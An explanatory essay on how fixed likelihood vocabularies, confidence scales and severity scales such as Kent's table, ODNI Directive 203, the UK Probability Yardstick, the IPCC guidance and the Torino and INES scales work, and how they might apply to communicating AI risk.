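# Fixed vocabularies and graded scales for communicating AI risk to officials and the public

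## What fixed risk vocabularies and scales are, and why ordinary words fail

A fixed risk vocabulary is a set of words whose meanings an organisation defines and publishes before anyone uses them to describe a danger. A graded scale does the same with ranked levels, often marked by numbers or colours. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists, nuclear regulators and asteroid watchers have used such systems for decades, and governments, AI companies and scientific panels now apply them to artificial intelligence. A minister or newspaper reader may see "likely", "high" or "critical" without knowing whether anyone has defined the word. Most of the evidence on why definitions matter comes from intelligence work, and the best-known case is more than seventy years old.

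### The "serious possibility" of 1951

On 20 March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for the president and senior officials, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The extract in *Yugoslavia*, a CIA briefing paper from that spring, shows that the agencies admitted they could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided anything. But the Soviet satellite states were arming and their propaganda was getting louder, so the agencies concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

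Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel that supervised the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was jolted, because he and his staff had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his fellow Board members what they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. This bothered him more than the official's misreading, because the Board had worked over the sentence together and approved it without ever agreeing on what it meant.

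In May the agencies returned to the question. The CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) lists new Soviet equipment, troop movements and border incidents, and concludes that these gave "added emphasis" to the same phrase. Readers could not tell whether the odds had gone up, because the phrase gave no number. The invasion never came, but that doesn't settle who on the Board was right, since something with a 65 per cent chance fails to happen about one time in three.

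One phrase in one document is weak evidence, so Wark, a colleague of Kent's, tested more expressions. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark sent 41 expressions to intelligence analysts, 240 of whom replied, and a shorter list to policy staff, 63 of whom replied. Each person marked the chance out of 100 that an expression conveyed. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 per cent of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met this standard, with 90 per cent of analysts close to 75. "Serious possibility" failed, with answers ranging from about 25 to 95 and barely half of the analysts close to the most common answer, 60.

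Some ordinary words do work, since 16 of the 41 expressions passed. Many of those that failed were hedges such as "possibly", "might", "could" and "suggests". Policy staff tended to give expressions lower numbers than analysts did. For example, "highly likely" most often meant 90 to an analyst and 80 to a policy officer. Wark's survey was informal, and he admitted that people who disliked putting numbers on words had probably not replied.

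A smaller but more famous survey appears in Heuer's *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* (1999), a chapter of a CIA book on analysis. It printed the answers of 23 NATO officers who read sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. The officers broadly agreed on "better than even", but their answers varied widely for most of the other phrases. Heuer took the results from a 1977 handbook on decision analysis. Later writers, including Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, sometimes credit the survey to Kent, but Kent's essay contains no such survey. The officers already knew the scale that Kent had proposed, yet their answers did not follow it. This suggests that publishing definitions is not enough, and it is one reason why modern comprehension experiments matter.

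Kent's proposal itself was short:

| Phrase | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, had begun with eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They gave that up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them anyway. They then started from the numbers instead. In the resulting scale, a 15 per cent chance has no phrase because it falls between the bottom two rows. Kent reserved "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate.

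### Four things a risk statement can grade

Kent's table deals with likelihood, meaning how probable an event is within a stated period. The period is easy to leave out and changes everything. Heuer gives the example of an event with a 5 per cent chance in the coming month and puts its chance over a year at 60 per cent. (He multiplied by twelve. If the months are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent, which is still a very different warning from 5.)

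Severity is how much harm an event does or would do. Confidence is how good the evidence behind a judgement is, and how much experts agree on it. It differs from likelihood, though people often confuse the two. The chance of heads on a fair coin is 50 per cent, and the evidence for that is excellent. A hunch about an untried weapon may also be 50 per cent, with almost no evidence behind it. For AI there is also capability, which is what a model can do, whether or not anybody does harm with it.

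A sentence from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a post of December 2025, shows how easily these can be confused. The company wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability". "High" grades capability here, and OpenAI defined it straight afterwards: a model that can build working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the defenders, or that meaningfully helps with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The sentence gives no likelihood. "As though" marks a planning assumption, and "could" is one of the words that failed Wark's test. Kent had noticed that analysts used "could" both for "this may happen" and for "they are able to do this". The sentence doesn't grade severity or confidence either, although OpenAI did offer some evidence that scores on a test made of hacking puzzles had risen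 from 27 to 76 per cent in three months.

Press reports then changed OpenAI's wording. Axios' headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), replaced capability with risk and "could" with "likely", which would mean about 75 per cent on Kent's table. The article below it quotes the original correctly. Reuters' *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose 'High' Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) has "could" in the text but no qualifier in the headline. Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) kept the planning assumption but also replaced capability with risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* described the capability levels accurately, then quoted a security executive who mistook them for levels of risk.

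The announcement was hard to classify even in a specialist catalogue. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, recorded it in *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). The entry's "Severity" field contains "AI hazard", which indicates that no harm has happened yet, but not how bad the harm would be.

This is coverage of a single announcement, and nobody tested how readers understood it. The mistake still matters because a capability level doesn't account for safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, and a very capable model behind strict access controls may pose less of it than a weaker model that anyone can download. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) explains that the difference had mattered little before because the company's models had been too weak to pose severe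 risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Once models are capable enough to pose such risks, how much risk remains depends on the safeguards.

### Three instruments

A likelihood key is a published table that ties each probability word to a range of percentages. Kent's was an early attempt, and official keys came later. Intelligence offices and scientific panels write them, and their most important readers are officials deciding whether to prepare for something. Heuer imagines an ambassador in Cairo who reads that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the embassy. The ambassador can take the phrase to confirm a prior estimate of one in a hundred, in which case the embassy does little, or one in four, in which case it may do a good deal. A key stops the ambassador from fitting the phrase to either estimate, provided the ambassador reads by it.

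Describing harm requires a severity scale, an ordered set of levels with stated criteria for each. Regulators, safety agencies and international bodies typically write these scales, and investigators, emergency services and the public read them. The level helps determine the size of the response, which could be a database entry, a formal inquiry or an evacuation. Readers need to know whether a rating describes an accident that has happened or one that somebody fears.

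Capability tiers, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", grade what a model can do. Companies write them mainly for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This year's frontier model will be ordinary in a few years, but a tier is supposed to keep the same meaning as models improve. People inside the company read the tier first, to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the leadership can approve or reject recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Governments, customers and journalists read the tier afterwards, usually with less of its definition available to them.

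Severity scales and capability tiers are ordinal scales. Their levels are ranked, but the steps between them need not be equal, so adding or multiplying the numbers can mislead. Kent describes a code that graded the content of intelligence reports from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (probably false), with 6 for reports that nobody could judge. Averaging a 2 ("probably true") and a 6 gives a 4 ("doubtful"), even though the 6 is not a judgement of whether the report is true.

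Ratings expressed in words are hard to combine without knowing what led to them. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) considers an organisation that receives two warnings of the same cyberattack, each with "middle" confidence. The pair is reassuring if both senders started out alarmed and then calmed down, but more alarming than either warning alone if both started out relaxed and then began to worry. The organisation cannot tell from the word "middle" which has happened. For the same reason, two "High" ratings for an AI model, say in cybersecurity and in biology, do not add up to a "Critical" rating.

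### What a good system has to do

Different readers have to understand a risk term in the same way. Wark's threshold, which requires 70 per cent of people to answer within 10 points of the most common answer, is a usable test of this. An international system has to pass it in more than one language. Rakotondravony and colleagues asked 250 people across five languages to match probability phrases to pictures of odds, and found that the phrases did not correspond one-to-one between languages.

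Even if everyone understands what "90 per cent" means, the estimate itself may be wrong. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the Dartmouth political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected over 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 national security officials. When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it turned out true only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

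A level should also prompt a known action, or the Cairo ambassador is no better off than before. And it has to resist manipulation. Kent asked who was going to tell the director of the CIA, who chaired the final meeting, that the revision he had just written was not permissible. Customers also applied pressure, demanding estimates on subjects where none was possible and threatening to go elsewhere if they did not get them.

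These last two requirements are in tension. Once "High" obliges a company to delay a release or pay for expensive safeguards, the people who assign the level have a reason to choose the one just below it. They would find it much easier to assign a label honestly if it had no consequences, but the label would also be much less useful.

### The charge of false precision

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the whole project was a mistake. One told him that he was giving language "a bogus precision" through artificial definitions. They argued that if the evidence could not support even "probably", a loose phrase like "may well" conveyed roughly as much as the writer knew. They also argued that many readers are poets too, and will take away only a general impression however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent granted this second argument, though he said he deplored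 it. The results from the 23 NATO officers tend to support it. Kent dropped the idea of printing his chart in every estimate, and the CIA conceded in its later introduction to his essay that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

The same complaint comes up in cybersecurity, where an expert told Kantor and colleagues that most confidence ratings carry "a false sense of precision" when they rest on one analyst's opinion. Friedman's results lend this some support, since an official who says 90 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time has claimed knowledge he did not have.

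But Friedman could measure the error only because the officials gave numbers. If they had written "serious possibility" 60,000 times instead, nobody, including the officials, could have shown that they were overconfident. A writer who uses vague wording is also still guessing. Kent had 65 per cent in mind when he approved the Yugoslav estimate, but the phrase hid that number from his readers. A key can also allow for ignorance by using wide bands, which is why Kent cut eleven phrases to five.

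The objection is harder to answer when it concerns how people use numbers after an estimate is released. Kent recalls a table that set out how a foreign power might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The estimators printed a warning over it in red against using it without the accompanying cautions, because they expected somebody to do so. AI forecasts often concern systems that nobody has built, and headlines already omit the qualifiers attached to company tiers. Under Kent's rule, some forecasts about unbuilt systems should be described only as "possible", with no odds given.

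## Defining words for likelihood and confidence

Kent's scale had five phrases, and his colleagues were free to ignore it. Today's official keys have at least seven phrases, and the organisations that publish them tell their writers to follow them. The American, British and climate keys are the obvious ones to borrow for AI, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

The American key grew out of an intelligence failure. The US estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a law in 2004 requiring checks on whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned this requirement into rules for analysts in 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from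 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), applies to all US intelligence agencies.

British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes for outside readers. The public also sees the Yardstick's terms in the assessments of the war in Ukraine that Defence Intelligence posts on Twitter.

The climate key comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set it out for the fifth round of reports, and the IPCC kept it for the sixth.

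| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, ≈95% to <100% | Virtually certain, 99–100%; extremely likely*, 95–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, ≈80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, ≈55–75% | Likely, 66–100%; more likely than not*, >50–100% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, ≈40% to <50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
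| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, ≈25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, ≈10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, >0% to ≈5% | Extremely unlikely*, 0–5%; exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

The asterisks mark three extra terms that IPCC authors may use "when appropriate".

### Where the bands begin and end

The American scale has no gaps between its bands. Every probability from 1 to 99 per cent has a word, whereas 15 per cent fell between two phrases on Kent's scale. But 79 and 81 per cent get different words, although no analyst could tell such estimates apart. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls the scale restrictive, thinks analysts seldom consult it, and remembers debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". The contributor would have been content to tell the customer that the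 event was likely and "more than probable". Directive 203 gives "likely" and "probable" the same meaning, so the complaint is itself slight evidence that analysts need a key to define these words.

The British yardstick leaves a gap of about five percentage points between each band and the next, so an estimate of 22 per cent has no term. The UK government gives no reason for the gaps, but the "approximately" signs suggest that it expects analysts to estimate to the nearest 5 per cent. If they do, every estimate from 5 to 95 per cent has a term except 50, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 per cent and "likely" starts at about 55.

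The IPCC's likelihood bands are nested. "Likely" means 66 to 100 per cent and "very likely" means 90 to 100 per cent, so anything very likely is also likely. Most IPCC terms therefore set only a minimum or a maximum. "Likely" suits authors who are sure the chance is at least 66 per cent but can't say how much higher it is. But a reader who knows that "very likely" was available may assume that the authors rejected it, and take "likely" to mean 66 to 90 per cent. Mastrandrea and colleagues also let authors treat the boundaries as "fuzzy", so 65 per cent might count as likely.

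All three organisations use seven basic terms, two more than Kent thought readers could use. The IPCC also has extra terms, which illustrate why Kent chose fewer. "Extremely unlikely" means at most 5 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 per cent, but ordinary English does not rank the two adverbs. ODNI gave each of its seven bands a second name, so an analyst can write "remote" for "almost no chance" or "highly improbable" for "very unlikely". It strongly encourages analysts to stay within one set of names and requires a disclaimer in any report that mixes them.

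The scales also differ at their ends. The American scale runs from 1 to 99 per cent. The British one runs from just above 0 to just below 100, so an analyst can use it to express any chance, however small, but never certainty. The IPCC's bands include 0 and 100, and its reports may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming.

These organisations also disagree about when to use words. The UK government prefers them because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look more precise than it is. Mastrandrea and colleagues would rather that authors with enough information give a range or a full probability distribution instead. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main report series, according to a history on the CIA's website. The British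 objection to a single figure doesn't apply to a range such as "55 to 75 per cent", which is exactly as vague as "likely" and which readers can understand without consulting a table.

### Three probabilities on three keys

| Chance | US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 15% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
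| 0.5% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |

Suppose experts put the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack within five years at 60 per cent. Analysts in London and Washington would both call it "likely". A scientific panel that had adopted the IPCC scale would have to write "about as likely as not" or, using one of the scale's optional terms, "more likely than not". A journalist comparing the reports would think they disagreed, even though they were all based on the same estimate.

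American analysts and climate scientists both use "very unlikely", but the American range is 5 to 20 per cent, while the IPCC's goes no higher than 10 per cent. A 15 per cent risk is therefore "very unlikely" only on the American scale. A reader who learned the phrase from climate reports will take an American warning to mean at most a one in ten chance, when the analysts may have meant one in five.

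ODNI requires American analysts to use one of its terms for any expression of likelihood, but the lowest, "almost no chance", starts at 1 per cent. An analyst who estimates a probability of 0.5 per cent therefore has to stretch that term below its stated range or depart from the table. The IPCC's bands nest, so an IPCC author with the same estimate has to choose among four terms that all apply: exceptionally unlikely, extremely unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely.

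### Small chances of very large harms

The bottom of the scale matters for a possible AI catastrophe, though it hardly matters for many intelligence questions, where an official would treat chances of 0.5 and 2 per cent in much the same way. If one estimate of the chance that an AI system causes a disaster in the coming year is 0.1 per cent and another is 4 per cent, both are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick. Both are also "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale, though a careful author could separate them with narrower terms.

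If the disaster would kill a million people, a 0.1 per cent chance of it means 1,000 expected deaths, and a 4 per cent chance means 40,000. If the same risk recurred every year for a decade, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 per cent at the lower estimate and about one in three at the higher. A government might reasonably respond to the lower estimate with research and monitoring, and to the higher one by stopping the system's release. An official who reads only "remote chance" cannot tell which response fits.

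British officials work with far smaller chances elsewhere. An event generally enters the national security risk assessment only if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year, according to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). "Remote chance" covers everything from that threshold up to 5 per cent, which is 5,000 times higher.

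More words would not help much, because "extremely" and "exceptionally" are already hard to rank. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the unlikely extremes separately, with numbers where possible, because rare outcomes matter greatly when they are large, lasting or irreversible. Such small probabilities are hard to defend for AI systems that nobody has built. But experts who cannot tell whether a probability is 0.1 or 4 per cent can still write "0.1 to 4 per cent", so officials know that the chance may be tiny but is not certain to be.

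### From evidence to confidence

Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we do not know." The IPCC has a second scale for that situation, based on two separate gradings.

IPCC authors first grade the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. The authors then grade the agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Confidence rises with both grades, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". The guidance does not fix a confidence level for each combination of grades, so two teams with the same grades may choose different levels. Each team must explain its choice in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

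How authors report a finding depends on how they grade its evidence and agreement. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give a confidence level or a probability. If only one of these holds, they do so when possible and otherwise report the gradings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only the gradings.

A panel could apply this method to the claim that a certain kind of AI model helps novices carry out cyberattacks. Several independent, well-run experiments with similar results would count as robust evidence. If researchers still disputed whether the experiments resembled real attacks, agreement might be only medium. The panel could then choose high confidence, or perhaps medium, and explain why. It would add a likelihood only if it could also estimate the probability of a defined outcome.

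Mastrandrea and colleagues describe six states of knowledge and allow likelihood words only in the top three. In the lowest state, scientists barely understand a quantity or cannot measure it, and authors should not even assign confidence. In the next two, scientists know only the direction of a change or only its order of magnitude. In the top three, they can give a range, a probability for an event or a full distribution. Many questions about catastrophic AI risk probably belong in the bottom three, so a panel that adopted the IPCC's rules along with its vocabulary would often be unable to use likelihood words.

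The guidance also suggests that each author write down a figure before the group discusses the estimate, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. In 1951, the members of Kent's Board had given their figures only after their discussion.

British intelligence has a simpler scale of "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence. Analysts consider what information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. Including volatility would suit AI, because a careful test of one model may give officials little information about the model that replaces it a few months later. Cybersecurity, which supplies much of the evidence on AI misuse, had no common practice for expressing confidence when Kantor and colleagues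 looked in 2017, though nearly everyone they consulted wanted one. One state official rated a warning "high" if analysis or several sources had confirmed it, "medium" if it came from a single source, and "low" if someone had only noticed suspicious activity.

### How confidence and likelihood combine

Readers can easily confuse likelihood with confidence when both appear in the same sentence, so ODNI bars analysts from combining them, as in "we have low confidence that an attack is very likely". The analyst must instead write that an attack is very likely, then say in a new sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because, for example, it rests on a single source.

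IPCC authors combine likelihood and confidence terms, but they disagree about what the combination means. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) describes two interpretations, using the IPCC's statement that Arctic sea ice "very likely" decreased in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. Some authors would read this as the IPCC's own judgement that the probability is at least 90 per cent, and think that "very high confidence" would have told readers much the same thing. They choose between the two scales according to whether the evidence is numerical. Other authors read "very likely" as the result of a particular model or statistical analysis. They may still doubt the model, so they rate their confidence in the finding separately.

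The IPCC encouraged the confusion between confidence and probability by tying confidence levels to odds such as "about 8 out of 10" in its fourth round of reports. Mastrandrea and colleagues then told authors not to treat confidence as a probability, but also let them omit the confidence level whenever it was high or very high. When "likely" appears without a confidence level in an IPCC report, it therefore includes an unstated claim about the evidence, which readers will notice only if they know the rules.

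Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed a mathematical solution. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical reply to them, explains the proposal and then rejects it. Their example is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Authors would collect possible probability curves for it and sort them by plausibility. The most plausible curves form a small set, which might correspond to medium confidence. Adding the next most plausible curves makes a larger set, with high confidence.

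The authors would express how probable warming above 6°C is by finding the lowest and highest probabilities that any curve in the set gives it. In the example, the small set contains two curves, which give nearly zero and just under 10 per cent, so the authors write "very unlikely (medium confidence)". The larger set can only keep or widen that range. If the range stretched to 30 per cent, the authors could also correctly write "unlikely (high confidence)", giving up precision to gain confidence.

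The reply argues that IPCC authors have no suitable curves to sort. Most published curves use only part of the evidence, such as ancient climates or the recent temperature record, so they don't represent what anyone believes given all the evidence, and a range taken from them isn't a meaningful probability. Curves that combine the evidence are rare even for climate sensitivity, and nobody has a principled way to rank those that fit the same evidence.

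This is a strong objection to the scheme as a calculation. The idea behind it is still usable, because an expert can say "very probably below 30 per cent, and my best guess is below 10" without drawing any curves. AI panels, which depend heavily on expert judgement, could ask for answers in that form.

Others would change the scales themselves. Janzwood describes a 2017 proposal by Mach and colleagues to drop the confidence scale and grade "scientific understanding" on five levels. Janzwood would keep both scales, but have authors name the model behind a likelihood and state separately how much they trust the finding. One IPCC author whom Janzwood interviewed thought that combining the scales would mostly confuse writers and readers. The American rule of putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences avoids some of that confusion with almost no extra effort.

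Another advantage of the British definition is that it treats confidence partly as a guide to how easily a judgement could change, which helps officials decide whether to wait for more evidence. Waiting will probably add little to a 10 per cent estimate held with high confidence, but another month of testing may be worthwhile if confidence is low.

### How authors use the rules in practice

Written rules have not produced uniform use of terms, even inside the IPCC. Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people involved in the two later ones. Confidence terms made up 79, 94 and 98 per cent of the uncertainty language in the three summaries for policymakers. In the report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter with a large share of the report's physical scientists contained 71 per cent of the likelihood terms, so whether a term appeared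 depended partly on who was writing.

Low-certainty findings were fairly common in the IPCC's chapters but almost disappeared from the summaries. Space was short, and governments have to approve the text. One author expected them to ask why the IPCC was telling them about things it did not know. An AI panel that did the same would probably leave poorly understood catastrophic risks out of its summary, which is the part ministers read. The IPCC's guidance, which reserves low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern", offers some protection if authors are willing to use it.

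Another author often wanted to write "likely" or "unlikely" but had no numbers to justify either word, so used phrases such as "it is expected that" instead. This preserved the official meaning of "likely" but gave readers an undefined expression. Interviewees blamed much of the unevenness on lack of time, and some teams added the uncertainty terms after writing the text.

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of IPCC authors from the sixth assessment round. Among physical scientists, 81 per cent said they followed the confidence guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers and social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered that question, so the size of the gap is uncertain. One respondent complained of being "shoehorned" into language that handles human choices and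 values badly. AI risk also depends on what people decide to do with the technology, so a fixed vocabulary for describing it could draw the same complaint.

The survey then asked authors what range of probabilities they would attach to a likelihood term paired with a confidence level. Half of the ranges for "likely" with high confidence fell within the IPCC's band, as did 42 per cent of those for "very unlikely" with high confidence. With medium confidence, the shares fell to 18 and 20 per cent. The authors' estimates moved closer to 50 per cent when confidence was medium, which suggests that they let confidence affect their reading of likelihood despite the instructions. The public also reads IPCC terms as closer to 50 per cent than the authors intend, according to Budescu (2016). Low evidence with low agreement is the one combination for which the guidance asks authors to give those gradings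 without a confidence level, but only 12 per cent declined to give one.

Many people skipped questions, and those who answered may not be typical. But the respondents had been chosen to write the reports, so if they often miss the bands, a key borrowed for AI will need to be supported by training and editing.

### A proposal for AI safety writers

In *AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Egg Syntax (2024) asked the AI safety field to adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms. The post lists all ten terms, including the three optional ones, with the IPCC's percentages, from "virtually certain" (99–100%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). The proposal is mainly for position papers and other writing for the public, especially writing that estimates risks. Egg Syntax did not expect people to look up definitions for an informal chat, and thought numbers were often better than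 words.

The argument rests on a comparison with climate science, which also deals in probabilities and attracts public controversy. Some critics argue in bad faith and will not care about definitions, but Egg Syntax suspects that most lay people who disagree are honestly confused and that clearer wording would help them. The IPCC's terms have also been used for about thirty years in a hostile debate, and a reader who has learned them for one subject could apply them to another. That last benefit is limited because a reader of British or American intelligence reports would have learned different probability ranges for the same words.

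Egg Syntax raised the most serious objection in the post itself. AI safety researchers sometimes discuss probabilities more extreme than 1 or 99 per cent, and if "virtually certain" means at least 99, there is no separate word for 99.99. The post recommends using numbers in such cases. This is sensible, but it means the vocabulary stops being useful where the most alarming and most reassuring estimates diverge.

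One commenter suggested putting the figures in brackets after the word, as in "likely (75%)", so that nobody needs a separate table. Egg Syntax agreed that this was often an improvement. Another commenter pointed to the UK yardstick, which officials already use across the British government. Its ranges don't overlap, but it is coarser at the extremes. Egg Syntax had not known of the intelligence agencies' work when writing the post.

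The discussion also covered the Kesselman list, a set of terms with separate and roughly equal ranges that the essayist Gwern uses. Egg Syntax preferred the IPCC's nested bands for a good reason: researchers more often want to say "at least 66 per cent" than "56 to 70 per cent". But Egg Syntax then described the difference between "likely" and "very likely" as one of "confidence level", the confusion that the IPCC created its second scale to prevent. The proposal adopts the likelihood table without that second scale, so a writer could use identical words for a 5 per cent ceiling based on years of data and one based on a guess.

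There is little sign that the field adopted the idea. About a year later, the AI Alignment Forum's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page listed the post with 15 points and one comment, although the copy on LessWrong, a sister site, drew more discussion. Egg Syntax could only ask others to adopt the idea, while intelligence bodies can set rules for their analysts. PHIA, the office that oversees British intelligence assessment, tells analysts in its *Common Analytical Standards* to use the yardstick and to explain any other probability wording. ODNI has agencies train their analysts in its standards every year and review finished reports against them. An AI company or a scientific panel could impose similar rules on its own reports without waiting for the rest of the field to agree.

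## Building a scale for the severity of AI harms and incidents

Even when "likely" is well defined, the word doesn't indicate how much harm an event would do. Astronomers and nuclear regulators publish scales that rate a danger or an accident with a single number, and people who want a similar scale for AI often start from these.

### The asteroid and nuclear scales

The Torino scale rates the danger of a particular asteroid hitting Earth in the next hundred years. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel proposed it at the United Nations in 1995, and it takes its name from Turin, where astronomers adopted a revised version in 1999. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the energy the impact would release. Astronomers work out the probability from the asteroid's orbit and the energy from its speed and estimated mass, then read the level off a chart.

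An asteroid with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing local destruction is a 3, and one with the same chance of devastating a region is a 4. Levels 8, 9 and 10 are only for collisions that are certain, and a 10 would wreck the global climate. An asteroid that will definitely flatten one town therefore ranks higher, at 8, than one that might end civilisation, which is at most a 7 until its collision is certain. Levels change as astronomers make better measurements, and most of the worrying asteroids eventually drop back to 0.

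The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to grade events that have already happened. Its levels run from 1, an "anomaly", to 7, a "major accident", and its designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A release of radioactive material equivalent to hundreds or thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 is rated 5, and one equivalent to thousands to tens of thousands is rated 6. Because 7 is the highest level, Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, although Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much radioactive material.

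INES also covers accidents that nearly happened. Officials consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage to the barriers that hold radiation inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems, then give the event the highest level that any of these justifies. An event that leaves a plant with no working safety systems can still be rated level 3, even if no radioactive material is released.

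AI has no measurement equivalent to an asteroid's orbit or the becquerels of radioactivity released in a nuclear accident. Two astronomers with the same observations will calculate nearly the same impact probability, but no physics connects a model's test scores to the chance that it will help cause a disaster. No single quantity captures the harm afterwards either, since a deepfake fraud costs money, a mistaken diagnosis injures a patient and a leak of private messages may do neither. INES also relies on knowing which safety systems a reactor should have, so that officials can count the ones that failed, but AI developers have no agreed list. Unlike an announcement about an asteroid, a warning about an AI system can change the risk, because people may respond by fixing, attacking or abandoning the system.

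### Two attempts to copy the Torino scale

In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger proposed a colour scale for global catastrophes. Its six colours, from white to purple, correspond to ranges of probability over the next hundred years. They rated AI red. Nanotechnology, synthetic biology and full-scale nuclear war were orange, natural pandemics and global warming were yellow, and asteroids were green.

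Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe over a century, so Turchin and Denkenberger let experts choose the colour by how much prevention a risk requires when its probability is unknown. They argued that the right amount of prevention often depends little on the exact probability. That seems reasonable for some risks, since a government might want the same safety research whether the chance of disaster was 5 or 20 per cent.

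An official would normally look at the colour to see how much prevention is needed. If experts chose "red" because they think AI risk needs a lot of prevention, the official learns their policy recommendation but very little about the danger. Two experts could also both choose "red" when one thinks disaster is probable and the other thinks it is unlikely but cheap to prevent.

A reader of Turchin and Denkenberger's announcement pointed out that one colour cannot cover both some global warming, which is almost certain, and runaway warming, which is much less likely. Turchin agreed that there were two types, and suggested that a global catastrophe should probably be more like a single event, because otherwise cancer would qualify too. "AI risk" can likewise mean anything from gradual job losses to human extinction, so a colour rating for it means little unless the event is specified.

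The physicist Tommaso Dorigo sketched a Torino scale for AI in a post on Science 2.0. He suggested five bands of likelihood, from "very low" (0.0001 and below) to "very high" (0.5 and above), and three levels of severity. A low-severity threat affects only a limited region or system, a medium one causes major disruption to society, and a high one could end humanity. He combined likelihood and severity into an index from 0 to 10 and applied it to seven threats, including stock-market disruption, automated weapons and a superintelligence with goals opposed to ours.

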